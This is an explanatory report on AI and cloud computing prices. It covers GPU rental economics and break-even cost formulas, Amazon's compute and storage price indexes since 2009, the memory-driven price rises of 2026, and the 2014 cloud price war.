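# AI compute prices: how they have moved, what drives them and how well they can be forecast

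## What a price of computing is and which costs it must cover

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) either buy computing hardware or rent it by the hour. Leading AI companies with known spending breakdowns put 54% to 62% of all their spending into chips and the computing time to run them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. These costs are hard to predict. General cloud computing and storage became steadily cheaper for years. Rents for AI hardware also fell at first, then rose sharply through 2026 and began to slip in November.

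AI computing runs on accelerators, chips built for parallel arithmetic. Nvidia sells the most widely used kind, which it still calls graphics processing units (GPUs). Its main models are the A100 of 2020, the H100 and H200 of the "Hopper" generation, and the B200 and B300 of the "Blackwell" generation. It sells the Blackwell chips mostly in combined systems named GB200 and GB300. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium. Nearly all these companies send their designs to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, so accelerator output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can expand.

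Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the main hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, and they rent out part of what they own. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius mainly rent out accelerators. The best-known tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Some companies both use capacity and rent it out. SpaceX, for example, has its own AI laboratory and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Most of the AI computing power that Epoch AI can account for probably goes to users other than the best-known laboratories.

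### Four prices

"The price of compute" can mean the purchase price of a chip, the rent for one GPU-hour (the use of one accelerator for one hour), the price of a given amount of computation, or the price of a finished AI task. These prices do not necessarily move together. Suppose an older chip costs $25,000 and rents for $2.00 an hour, while its successor costs $40,000, rents for $3.00 an hour and does two and a half times as much arithmetic in that time. The purchase price has risen 60% and the hourly rent 50%, but the computation the older chip does in an hour costs $1.20 on the new one, 40% less than before. If better models and software have also halved the computation a task needs, a task that used to take an hour on the older chip now costs $0.60 on the new one, 70% less than before.

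| Invented example | Older chip | Newer chip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of the chip | $25,000 | $40,000 | +60% |
| Rent per GPU-hour | $2.00 | $3.00 | +50% |
| Price per unit of computation | $2.00 | $1.20 | −40% |
| Price of the finished task | $2.00 | $0.60 | −70% |

Nvidia's flagship chips have also risen in price while the price of computation has fallen. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, six times as much, yet by Epoch AI's figures the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

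A quoted purchase price may cover only the chip or the whole server around it. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 or H200 at $22,000 to $30,000, that of a GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000 and that of a GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000. But buyers seldom install a bare chip, and a complete GB200 rack with 72 GPUs costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, by one estimate that Epoch cites. The owner also has to pay for the building, the cooling and the grid connection.

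Tenants pay for time on a machine, and how much they get done in that time varies widely. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, ran eight language models on a server with eight B200s, at many settings. Use of a single resource, such as memory bandwidth, differed between workloads by a factor of up to 45, although at a flat rate they would all have cost the same per hour.

The price per unit of computation therefore depends on how computation is measured. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts every accelerator into "H100-equivalents" by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that each can perform. This theoretical peak leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that, on an index that includes them, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A price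 corrected for what the product can do is called a quality-adjusted price, and the choice of correction can matter as much as the price itself. Under any measure, the cost of computation on a given chip running the same software rises in exact proportion to the rent, so a customer can offset a rent increase only by moving to a better chip or using the old one more efficiently.

Finished tasks have become cheaper much faster than hardware has. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In a summary of that work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025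 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. They estimate that costs fell six times as fast as compute prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall of five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics test and about a threefold fall on another. Tasks can get cheaper even when rents rise, because rent is only one part of a task's cost and the amount of computing per task has shrunk by far more than any rent has risen.

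### On-demand, spot and contract rents

Rents come in several kinds. The on-demand price is the posted price for capacity rented by the hour, without commitment. The spot price applies to spare capacity that the provider may take back at short notice. The provider and customer negotiate a contract price for a fixed term, from a few months to five years. All ten providers in the survey by McDougall and colleagues offered on-demand rental and nine offered some form of reservation, but only five listed spot capacity.

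Most of the money in the GPU rental market goes through contracts, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, an early-2026 study by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the market. AI laboratories dominate the four- and five-year deals, which often cover clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts. On-demand providers keep their prices fixed for long periods and let utilisation (the share of available hours for which a machine is rented out) vary instead. A posted price can therefore stay the same while demand changes considerably.

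### The full cost of an hour

What would a rent have to be for the owner to break even? The owner pays for the machine at the start and must recover that sum, with a return for lenders and shareholders, from the hours it manages to sell before the machine becomes worthless. Per rented hour:

full cost = (capital × annuity factor) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation) + power + operations

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The annuity factor is the fraction of the original outlay that the owner must collect each year, in equal payments, to recover the outlay and earn the required return. For a cost of capital *r* and a life of *n* years:

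annuity factor = *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>)

For example, if a GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the server, network and building, the owner must collect about $13,190 a year to recover that capital over five years at a 10% cost of capital (an annuity factor of 0.264). At 80% utilisation, the GPU is rented for 7,008 hours a year, so the capital cost is $1.88 per rented hour. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's database. At 1.4 kilowatts and $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $0.11 an hour, bringing the total to $1.99 before staff and maintenance.

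Most of that figure depends on assumptions about how long the machine will earn revenue and how much of that time customers will rent it. The table shows the capital cost per rented hour, before power, as these assumptions change and the other inputs stay the same.

| Life | 60% utilisation | 80% utilisation | 95% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.83 | $2.87 | $2.42 |
| 5 years | $2.51 | $1.88 | $1.58 |
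| 7 years | $1.95 | $1.47 | $1.23 |

The same $50,000 machine must therefore rent for between $1.23 and $3.83 an hour to pay for itself, depending on the assumptions. At the same rent, a pessimistic owner can expect a loss and an optimistic one a comfortable profit. The relevant lifetime is how long the machine can earn more than it costs to run, which may differ from the useful life a company adopts in its accounts. If the owner could sell the machine for $5,000 after five years, the required rent would fall by only about 12 cents an hour.

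Published cost estimates often leave out part of the formula. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the purchase price by the hours in the machine's life, then add power and a maintenance charge of 3% a year. They estimate about $0.79 an hour for an A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, compared with cloud rents of $2.82 to $5.64 for comparable hardware. Some of that gap is cost rather than profit. Their figure assumes a machine that is busy every hour for three years and, as they acknowledge, omits the host server, racks, networking and labour. It also omits the cost of capital, which at 10% would raise the depreciation part by a fifth. At 70% utilisation, the $0.79 becomes about $1.13 under their own rule.

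### A check against a one-gigawatt data centre

Epoch AI's cost model for 2026 covers a typical American hyperscaler's data centre with GB200 systems and one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, such a site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Epoch AI converts the building cost into an annual charge using annuity factors of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the longer-lived facility. With running costs included, the total is $8.5 billion a year.

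Converting this into a cost per GPU-hour requires the number of GPUs. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300s, which implies about 480,000 in a gigawatt. With that many GPUs, the site costs about $79,000 per GPU to build and $17,700 per GPU a year to own and run. The full cost is then $2.02 per GPU-hour if the owner sells every hour, or $2.53 at 80% utilisation. The conversion is rough because a GB200 draws less power than a GB300, so the real site would hold more GPUs and the cost per GPU would be somewhat lower.

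The result is about a quarter above the $1.99 in the illustration, mainly because of the chip. Fifty thousand dollars is too little for a new Blackwell GPU and everything around it, but about right for an H100. Public listings for H100 servers come to about $35,000 per GPU in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* puts everything except computing hardware at $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, which adds perhaps $15,000 to $20,000 per GPU for the building and its power equipment. The hub's estimate for a whole site is $44 billion per gigawatt, a sixth more than the $38 billion in the cost model, which comes from the same organisation, so the capital cost alone is fairly uncertain.

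The assumed life of the computing equipment creates a wider range of cost estimates. Epoch AI finds that the annual cost of the site rises to about $13 billion with a three-year life and falls to about $7 billion with a seven-year life. With the same GPU count and 80% utilisation, that is roughly $3.86 and $2.08 per GPU-hour, respectively.

### Why rents can leave full cost behind

The decision to buy a machine depends on its full cost. Once the owner has bought it, the purchase price is spent whether or not anyone rents the machine, so the relevant figure becomes the marginal cost, the extra cost of running a machine that is already installed. McDougall and colleagues make the same distinction. In the short run, a new customer who fills idle capacity costs the provider only power, while a customer who requires the provider to expand its fleet has to cover depreciation as well.

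If the going rent for the $50,000 machine drops to $1.00 an hour, each rented hour leaves 89 cents after 11 cents for power, or about $6,240 over a year at 80% utilisation. The owner needs $13,190 and so falls almost $7,000 short. Switching the machine off would lose the full $13,190, so renting it out is the better choice at $1.00, and even at 50 cents.

The short-run price floor is also very low in the large data centre. Epoch's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% and an overhead of 14% for cooling and other losses) imply an electricity bill of about $0.59 billion a year, or 14 cents per GPU-hour. All operating costs come to about 21 cents per GPU-hour, compared with a full cost of $2.02, counting idle hours. The remaining nine tenths or so is capital that the owner has already committed.

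In a glut with many owners competing to fill idle machines, each owner gains by undercutting the others as long as the rent exceeds marginal cost. In practice, rents may well stop falling before they reach marginal cost. An owner who expects a recovery will not sign a two-year contract at 30 cents an hour, and a large provider may leave some machines idle rather than offer a price cut that its existing customers would also demand. Rents below full cost also discourage orders for new machines, which eventually eases the glut, but this may be slow because existing machines can run for years.

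In a shortage, owners cannot add capacity until chips, memory, buildings and power connections are available, so rent depends on what the highest bidders will pay. The part of the rent above full cost is a scarcity premium, and costs set no upper limit on it. SemiAnalysis argued in early 2026 that AI tools returned five to ten times what users spent on them. If that is true of many users, rents could rise well above cost. High rents lead to new orders, and a rush of orders can push up server prices, which raises full cost for the next buyer while owners who bought earlier earn more. The rent on the $50,000 machine could therefore be $1.00 or $4.00 with no change in its purchase price or running costs.

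## Amazon's cloud compute and storage prices since 2009

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, has posted its prices online since 2009. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, recovered those prices for each quarter through the end of 2016 from copies of Amazon's web pages in the Internet Archive. They collected 4,079 prices for the compute service, EC2, which rents out virtual machines. Each virtual machine is a slice of a server that behaves like a separate computer. They also collected 5,340 prices for the database service, RDS, which adds database software to such a machine, and 445 for the storage service, S3, which rents out disk space by the month. The prices are for Amazon's sites in Virginia, California and Oregon.

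The posted price of any one machine stays the same for long stretches and then drops. But customers in 2016 could rent machines that did not exist in 2009, with faster processors and more memory, so posted prices alone do not show how much cheaper computing became.

### Two ways to build a price index

The problem barely arises for storage, because a terabyte held as much in 2016 as in 2009. Byrne and colleagues therefore used a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same item from one quarter to the next and chains the changes together. They followed the rate for each volume band separately, because Amazon charged less per terabyte to customers who stored more.

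The same method would fail for compute. If a provider launches a better machine at the old price and leaves its existing prices alone, no matched price changes and the index stays flat, although customers now get more for their money. A hedonic index avoids this by treating a machine as a bundle of characteristics, each with its own effect on the price. For every pair of neighbouring quarters, Byrne and colleagues estimated this regression:

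ln *P*<sub>*i,t*</sub> = *α* + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *β*<sub>*k*</sub> *X*<sub>*k,i,t*</sub> + *δ* *D2*<sub>*t*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*i,t*</sub>

- *P*<sub>*i,t*</sub> is the hourly price of machine type *i* in quarter *t*, and *α* is a constant.
- *X*<sub>*k,i,t*</sub> is the machine's value on characteristic *k*. Processor power, memory and disk space enter as logarithms. Yes-or-no variables cover the operating system, the region, solid-state disks and 64-bit processors.
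- *β*<sub>*k*</sub> is the effect of that characteristic on the price.
- *D2*<sub>*t*</sub> equals 1 in the second quarter of the pair and 0 in the first, so *δ* measures how far prices moved between the two quarters for a machine with the same characteristics.
- *ε*<sub>*i,t*</sub> is whatever part of the price the characteristics do not explain.

The quality-adjusted price change is *e*<sup>*δ*</sup> − 1, apart from a small correction for the bias from converting logarithms back into prices. Compounding the changes for all the pairs gives the index.

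Suppose a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory rents for 10 cents an hour. The median memory coefficient in the study is 0.63, so doubling the memory multiplies the price by 2<sup>0.63</sup>, or 1.55, and a machine with 8 gigabytes and the same processor should cost 15.5 cents. If the provider then replaces both machines with a new one that has 8 gigabytes and costs 11.1 cents, the lowest posted price rises 11%, but a machine of that quality costs 28% less than before, and *δ* is about −0.33.

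A single regression over all eight years would have given a gigabyte of memory the same value in 2009 as in 2016. Separate regressions for each pair of quarters avoid this, but their coefficients are less stable. The memory coefficient ranged from −0.74 to 0.85, and a negative value would mean that more memory makes a machine cheaper. The characteristics still explained at least 91% of the variation in prices in every pair. But only two of the 31 estimates of *δ* for compute differed from zero at the 5% significance level, so the index is a better guide to the large drops than to the small movements between them.

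### The fall from 2009 to 2016

The compute index fell from 100 at the start of 2009 to 48.7 at the end of 2016. It did not change in 20 of the 31 quarters, and about two thirds of the decline, in logarithmic terms, came in the first quarters of 2014 and 2016.

The largest drop, 28%, came in early 2014, just as Microsoft began to post prices for its own cloud. Amazon withdrew most of its machine types and introduced much better ones at roughly similar prices, so comparing only the posted prices would miss most of the change.

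| Amazon service | Period | Index at end (start = 100) | Published average fall per year | Compound fall per year | Largest fall in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Q1 2009 to Q4 2016 | 48.7 | 6.9% | 8.9% | 28% (Q1 2014) |
| Databases | Q2 2010 to Q4 2016 | 38.2 | 11.6% | 13.8% | 41% (Q2 2014) |
| Storage, first terabyte | Q1 2009 to Q4 2016 | 15.3 | 18.1% | 21.5% | 65% (Q1 2014) |

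Across all volume bands, storage prices fell by a published average of 17.3% a year. In early 2014 Amazon cut them by between 36% and 65%, depending on the volume. (The printed table gives 6.7% for one band, evidently a misprint for 60.7%, the only figure that reproduces the table's own average.)

The published average annual price declines are smaller than the indexes imply. For storage, the averages are four times the mean quarterly change, which understates a decline made up of a few large steps. For compute, Byrne and colleagues report a fall of 5.1% a year before 2014 and 10.5% a year from 2014 on. Their index also falls by 5.1% a year in the earlier period, but it falls by 14.5% a year from the end of 2013 to the end of 2016. Averaging the quarterly changes does not reproduce the 10.5% figure, so the index values are probably safer to use.

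In either version, compute prices appear to fall faster from 2014, mostly because of a single drop in the first quarter of that year. After that drop, the index fell by about 5% a year until the end of 2016, no faster than before. A forecast made at the end of 2013 by extending the earlier trend would have been badly wrong within three months. Expecting the new pace to continue would also have been a mistake, because the index then stayed flat for seven quarters.

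### What the indexes leave out

The indexes cover only Amazon; Byrne and colleagues also gathered prices from Microsoft and Google but left those indexes for later work. For compute they used only on-demand prices, although Amazon also sold cheaper reserved and spot capacity and gave discounts to heavy users. They suspect the different kinds of price move together over time but did not test this. A customer gradually moving from on-demand to reserved machines would have seen their average price fall faster than the index during the move and at the same rate as the index afterwards.

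The index was also built without figures for how much of each product Amazon sold, so every listed price counts equally, however few customers pay it. If customers were slow to switch in 2014, the average customer's costs fell later than the index did.

A hedonic index also assumes that the customer has a use for the better machine. Steve Cole, a cloud engineer, argues in FinOps Weekly's *The Cloud's New Normal* that most customers leave most of their machines' capacity unused. For them, a faster processor at the same price saves no money unless they can move to a smaller machine.

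In *Cloud Computing and National Accounting*, Coyle and Nguyen (2018) built price indexes for cloud services in the United Kingdom and found significant declines, as in the American indexes, both before and after adjusting for quality. To adjust for quality, they divided the prices of two common sizes of Amazon machine, from early 2010 to the third quarter of 2018, by Amazon's own rating of processor power. This method is simpler than the American regressions and leaves out memory, which affects price more than processor power does in those regressions, but it shows that the decline does not depend on one particular regression. The British index is weaker evidence about other providers because it also uses Amazon's prices, and Byrne and colleagues found that Amazon's price changes were very similar across its American regions. In *Cloud Computing, Cross-Border Data Flows and New Challenges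 for Measurement in Economics*, Coyle and Nguyen (2020) add that the price indexes in official statistics had missed the decline.

### Compute after 2016

Amazon's list prices for compute later stopped falling. Cole counts 107 price reductions across AWS between 2006 and 2021. The hourly price of one general-purpose line of machines fell from $0.350 for the first generation to $0.192 for the fifth and sixth, then rose with newer generations. Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis found in *Cloudspecs* that Amazon had not cut the on-demand price of any machine type since 2018. This seems to hold for ordinary processors, their main subject, but not for accelerators. Amazon cut the price of some machines with Nvidia GPUs by up to 45% in mid-2025, according to TechTarget's *Cloud infrastructure suffers AI growing pains*.

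Newer machines still did more work per dollar. Steinert and colleagues rented the same size of machine from successive generations and ran a general processor benchmark and two database workloads on each. Between 2015 and 2025, performance per dollar on the processor benchmark roughly tripled, though the increase would have been closer to twofold without Graviton, Amazon's own line of processors. On the database workloads, performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

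A doubling in ten years means the price of a given piece of work fell 6.7% a year, and a tripling means it fell 10.4% a year. These rates are close to the 8.9% annual fall in the compute index before 2017, so there is little sign that quality-adjusted prices are falling more slowly, even though posted prices stopped falling. The two measures are not quite comparable, because the benchmark compares each new generation with a 2015 machine while the index averages over everything on the price list. Customers also get the gain only if they move to the newer machines, and moving to Graviton means running software on a different type of processor from Intel's or AMD's.

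Amazon apparently kept little of the saving on processors for itself. Steinert and colleagues estimate that AMD's server processors improved by a factor of 1.7 per dollar of list price between 2017 and 2025, or about 7% a year, similar to the trend at AWS. They attribute the slow progress to the technology rather than to cloud providers' margins.

The price of ordinary memory chips fell by about two-thirds over the decade, but memory per dollar on Amazon's machines barely increased, except in one memory-heavy family introduced in 2016. Memory bandwidth per dollar doubled at AWS and tripled on hardware that companies bought themselves. Steinert and colleagues conclude that AWS closely followed the wider market, which seems too strong a claim for memory.

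Cole takes a harsher view, citing AWS's operating margin, which rose from 28.5% in 2022 to 37.0% in 2024. That margin covers everything AWS sells, so it cannot show on which products Amazon kept savings instead of passing them on to customers. Amazon's prices could also follow hardware costs over time while remaining far above them. In the comparison by Steinert and colleagues, smaller providers charged as little as a fifth of what the three main hyperscalers charged for ordinary virtual machines.

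By early 2025, some cloud prices were rising while others were falling. The Cloud Price Index from S&P Global, a financial data company, tracks 21 categories of cloud service. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, prices rose in eight categories and fell in three, but the overall trend was downward because the decreases were large. The benchmark for database machines rose 11.6% over the same period.

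### Storage prices and the cost of disks

S3 prices fell much faster than compute prices and then stopped falling. According to Cole, S3 cost $0.15 per gigabyte per month at its launch in 2006 and $0.023 after the last cut, a fall of 85%. The index for the first terabyte fell by the same percentage. Cole dates the last cut to December 2016, while Byrne and colleagues record it in the first quarter of that year. The price was still $0.023 in 2026.

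Disks became cheaper throughout the period, but how quickly is uncertain. Cole says, without citing a source, that the cost of storage media fell by roughly 30% a year, which is probably too high. At that rate, the capacity of a $300 disk would cost $12 nine years later, far less than such disks actually sell for. A storage service's costs also include servers, buildings, power and staff.

The next table therefore uses several assumptions. It shows the price S3 would have reached by the end of 2025 if Amazon had passed on all its savings on disks since the end of 2016 and its other costs per gigabyte had stayed the same.

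| Assumed annual fall in disk cost | If disks made up 30% of the 2016 price | If disks made up 60% of the 2016 price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.019 | $0.015 |
| 20% | $0.017 | $0.011 |
| 30% | $0.016 | $0.010 |

Amazon kept the list price of standard storage at $0.023, so it passed none of the saving on to customers through that price. On these assumptions it could have charged between 18% and 58% less. The true figure may be lower if other costs rose, and Cole reports that wholesale electricity prices in important data-centre markets rose by 267% over five years. It may be higher because denser disks let each server and each square metre of building hold more data.

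From 2009 to 2016, Amazon cut its storage prices by more than it saved on disks. The price of the first terabyte fell by 85%. If disk prices fell by 20% a year, they dropped by 82% over the same period, which would not explain the whole cut even if disks were the entire cost of the service. At Cole's rate of 30% a year, disks would have had to make up nine tenths of the cost to explain it. Amazon must therefore have reduced its other costs, its margin or both.

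Some customers could still save after 2016 by changing product. Amazon offers cheaper kinds of S3 storage, with slower retrieval, for data that customers seldom need, but a matched-model index of standard storage doesn't count the saving from switching to them. Customers also had to switch products to save on block storage, the virtual disks they attach to their machines. Cole notes that one solid-state type has always cost $0.10 per gigabyte per month. In late 2020 Amazon introduced a successor at $0.08.

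### Charges for moving data

Cloud customers also pay to move their data, and these charges have hardly fallen. By Cole's account, Amazon still charges $0.09 per gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes a month that a customer sends out to the internet. It also charges $0.01 per gigabyte in each direction for traffic between its own data-centre zones in the same region. Storing a terabyte in S3 for a month costs $23, while downloading it once costs $90. If a customer stores up to 10 terabytes and downloads all of it every month, halving the price of storage would cut their combined storage and transfer bill by only about 10%.

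Providers have also raised transfer charges or added new ones. In 2015 SoftLayer, IBM's cloud business, raised the price of sending out 5 terabytes from $35 to $615 for customers on an entry-level virtual server, Fortune (2015) reported. A source close to IBM told the magazine that most customers' total costs would probably fall because SoftLayer was changing other prices too. Since February 2024, AWS has charged $0.005 an hour, or $43.80 a year, for each public IPv4 internet address, which used to be free. In early 2026 Google raised the price of some transfers in North America from $0.04 to $0.08 per gigabyte. TechTarget reports that the increase applied to special connections with other networks, not to Google's general internet rates.

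A price index for compute or storage alone can therefore fall faster than a customer's bill. The difference matters most for businesses that move a lot of data relative to how much they store and process.

### The price rises of 2026

In 2026 many smaller providers raised the prices of existing products. Amazon's compute and storage indexes show hardly any such increases before 2017. webhosting.today (2026), a news site for the hosting industry, counted six large European providers that had raised existing prices by May. The affected products included virtual private servers (VPS), which are small virtual machines rented at a fixed monthly price. The main cause was a surge in memory and flash storage prices, as chip makers moved production towards high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI accelerators.

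| Provider and product | Start date in 2026 | Price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Netcup, new orders | 19 March | 24% |
| Hetzner, cloud servers in Germany and Finland | 1 April | 30–37% |
| OVHcloud, VPS | 1 April | 43–49% |
| Scaleway, compute | 1 June | 2–11% |
| OVHcloud, recent servers of the 2024 range | 1 September | 28% on average |
| OVHcloud, recent servers of the 2026 range | 1 September | 51% on average |

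The September figures come from Techzine's *OVHcloud warns*, where the largest single increase is 87%. One Hetzner cloud server went from €8.99 to €11.99 a month with no improvement in the machine. At the rate Amazon's compute index fell between 2009 and 2016, that increase reverses about three years of falling prices. The increases came in several rounds. Hetzner had announced three price changes in 2026 by late May, according to webhosting.today (2026). Leaseweb, another European host, introduced new list prices for VPS orders on 1 December (Maguire 2026, *New VPS prices from 1 December*).

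Providers differed in how they priced machines they already owned. OVHcloud's autumn increases for installed hardware were one-sixth to one-third as large as those for new orders, and in the spring it had capped increases on infrastructure from before 2025 at 2% to 6%. Its prices therefore partly reflected what it had paid for each machine. Hetzner's April increase applied to existing products as well as new orders, according to heise online's *Hetzner increases prices from April 1*. Hetzner cited higher running and hardware costs, but an owner can also charge more for an old machine because its replacement has become more expensive.

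Not every provider raised its prices. Contabo, a German competitor, had announced no increase by May and was selling VPS plans it had improved a year earlier. In the United States, the mid-sized providers Vultr, DigitalOcean and Linode made no comparable increases. OVHcloud left the price of its public cloud compute unchanged in the autumn but stopped including some storage and internet addresses in that price.

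webhosting.today argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were better protected because they buy memory under long-term contracts. Their wide margins may also have helped them absorb the cost. Amazon did raise some prices in 2026, by about 15% in January and about 20% in July, but for advance reservations of accelerators. The July change was not a general increase across Amazon's products, as the Miami Herald pointed out.

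Even cloud providers had trouble predicting their own prices. Octave Klaba, the head of OVHcloud, had expected some cloud services to rise in price by 5% to 10% by mid-2026, according to ITdaily's *OVH*. Prices for the company's newly installed cloud services rose by an average of 9% to 11%, close to his forecast, but its VPS prices rose by more than 40% in April. InfoQ's *OVHcloud Raises Prices as AI Memory Demand Reprices Non-AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the autumn round of increases covered most of its catalogue. OVHcloud has to order components twelve months ahead without knowing their final cost.

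## The cloud price war of 2014: overcapacity or a fight for market share

The 28% drop in Amazon's compute index came in early 2014, when Google, Amazon and Microsoft cut their cloud prices within a week. If cheaper hardware caused the cuts, prices should have kept falling for as long as hardware improved. If idle machines caused them, prices could have stopped falling, or risen, once customers had filled the machines. If the companies were competing for customers, they would have stopped cutting prices when they no longer gained from it.

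### Three companies cut prices in a week

Amazon and Microsoft were already cutting prices when the year began. AWS lowered its storage prices by 6% to 22% from 1 February. Microsoft had promised in April 2013 to match Amazon's prices for compute, storage and bandwidth, and it matched the new storage prices from 13 March, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Reduced Pricing on Storage*.

On 25 March Google made much larger cuts, lowering the price of virtual machines by 32% for all sizes and regions, and the price of BigQuery, its service for analysing large data sets, by 85% (Google, 2014). Customers who ran a machine for a whole month automatically got another 30% off. Urs Hölzle, the executive who announced the cuts, argued that hardware costs had fallen by 20% to 30% a year over five years, while public cloud prices had fallen by only 8%.

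Amazon responded the next day with cuts that took effect on 1 April. AIwire's *AWS Counters Google With Its Own Price Cuts* (2014) reported that Andy Jassy, then the head of AWS, played down the competition and said Amazon regularly passed its savings on to customers. Microsoft followed on 31 March. It matched Amazon's storage prices but not Google's lower ones, according to The Register (2014).

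| Provider | Announced | Cut in compute prices | Cut in storage prices | New storage price per gigabyte per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 March | 32% | About 68% for most customers | $0.026 |
| Amazon | 26 March | 10–40% (Linux machines) | 36–65% | $0.0275–0.030 |
| Microsoft | 31 March | Up to 35% | 44–65% | Same as Amazon |

The Amazon figures come from AWS (2014). Microsoft's 35% comes from SiliconANGLE (2014), which swapped the compute and storage percentages. Microsoft also introduced a "Basic" machine type that cost up to 27% less. CRN reported in *Microsoft Cuts Azure Pricing, Says Some Cloud Servers Are Now Cheaper* that part of that saving came from removing features, such as the automatic spreading of work across machines.

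Amazon's cloud revenue then fell between the first and second quarters for the first time, according to The Register's *SHOCK and AWS*. Amazon did not publish separate accounts for its cloud business until a year later. The table uses figures from Davis (2015), *Amazon.com Breaks Out AWS Cloud Revenues for First Time in Q1 Report*, and Amazon (2015).

| Quarter | AWS sales | Operating expenses | Operating income | Operating margin |
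|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2014 | $1,050m | $805m | $245m | 23.3% |
| Q2 2014 | $1,005m | $928m | $77m | 7.7% |
| Q3 2014 | $1,169m | $1,071m | $98m | 8.4% |
| Q4 2014 | $1,420m | $1,180m | $240m | 16.9% |
| Q1 2015 | $1,566m | $1,301m | $265m | 16.9% |

Customers were not leaving Amazon, whose finance chief said that usage in the second quarter was up by close to 90% on the year before. Sales rose 43%, so Amazon earned about 25% less per unit of usage, although it did not explain how it measured usage. If sales had kept growing at the first quarter's annual rate of 69%, they would have reached about $1.19 billion, roughly $180 million more than they did. That difference is close to the $168 million fall in operating income.

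### Did Amazon's prices fall before Google acted?

Byrne and colleagues date the 28% drop to the first quarter of 2014 and suspect that Amazon was responding to Microsoft's arrival. They say Google began posting prices only late in the year. Google's March announcement came six days before the quarter ended, so if the index is dated correctly, nearly all of the drop could have come before the announcement.

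However, the index probably dates price cuts a quarter too early. Its storage series has a 64.7% fall in the first quarter of 2014 for the smallest customers, which exactly matches Amazon's cut from $0.085 to $0.030 on 1 April. The 1 February cut, from $0.095 to $0.085, appears under the last quarter of 2013. The compute series has no change in the second quarter of 2014, although Amazon lowered the posted prices of its Linux machines by 10% to 40% on 1 April. Those cuts are almost certainly part of the 28%.

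Most of the drop therefore probably came after Google's announcement. But Amazon had cut the price of its M3 machines in late 2013 and added smaller M3 models in January, so some of the drop may have come earlier. The database series, which fell most in the second quarter, seems to be dated correctly.

The dates given for rivals' arrival are also doubtful. SiliconANGLE reported that Microsoft had been matching Amazon's cuts within days since early 2012, which it could hardly have done without public prices of its own. Google was cutting existing prices in March 2014. Both companies were already competing with Amazon by then, but it was new for Google to undercut Amazon by a wide margin.

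### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that costs had fallen. It assumes that hardware makes up most of the cost of a cloud service, that large providers can buy and run it ever more cheaply, and that they pass the savings on. Amazon had long described its price cuts this way. Redmond Channel Partner's *Amazon Cuts Cloud Pricing Again* (2012) reported that Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, had promised to keep lowering prices "even without any competitive pressure".

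Another possibility is that Amazon had been charging well above cost and could no longer do so once it had serious rivals. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand set out the theory behind this in 1883. If companies sell the same product and customers always choose the cheapest, any company can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others. Even two companies will therefore keep undercutting each other until the price reaches cost.

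Bertrand's argument assumes that each company can serve every customer, but a cloud company can rent out only the machines it has. In 1983 David Kreps and José Scheinkman analysed companies that first pay for capacity and then compete on price. In their model, companies that know demand in advance build too little capacity to start a price war, and prices stay above full cost.

In an invented example, two companies rent out identical machines. Each machine costs 2 cents an hour to run and 6 cents an hour to own, or 8 cents in total. Customers want 20,000 machines at a price of zero, and 1,000 fewer for each cent added to the hourly price.

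| Machines each company owns | Resulting price per hour | Result for the owners |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 12 cents | Profit of 4 cents an hour |
| 9,000 | Moves between 4.25 and 6.5 cents | Covers running costs but not the full cost of the machines |
| 18,000 or more | 2 cents | Covers running costs only |

With 4,000 machines each, both companies rent out everything at 12 cents, so neither would gain customers by cutting its price. With 9,000 each, they have idle machines and undercut each other. Once the price is low enough, one of them does better by raising its price and serving the customers its rival can't, so the price never settles. The example assumes that the cheaper company serves the customers who are willing to pay most. The price falls to the running cost, as in Bertrand's argument, only when each company could supply the entire market.

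The overcapacity explanation is that companies had already bought too many machines, and each preferred renting them out at a low price to leaving them idle. This would explain the price cuts even if no company wanted a price war.

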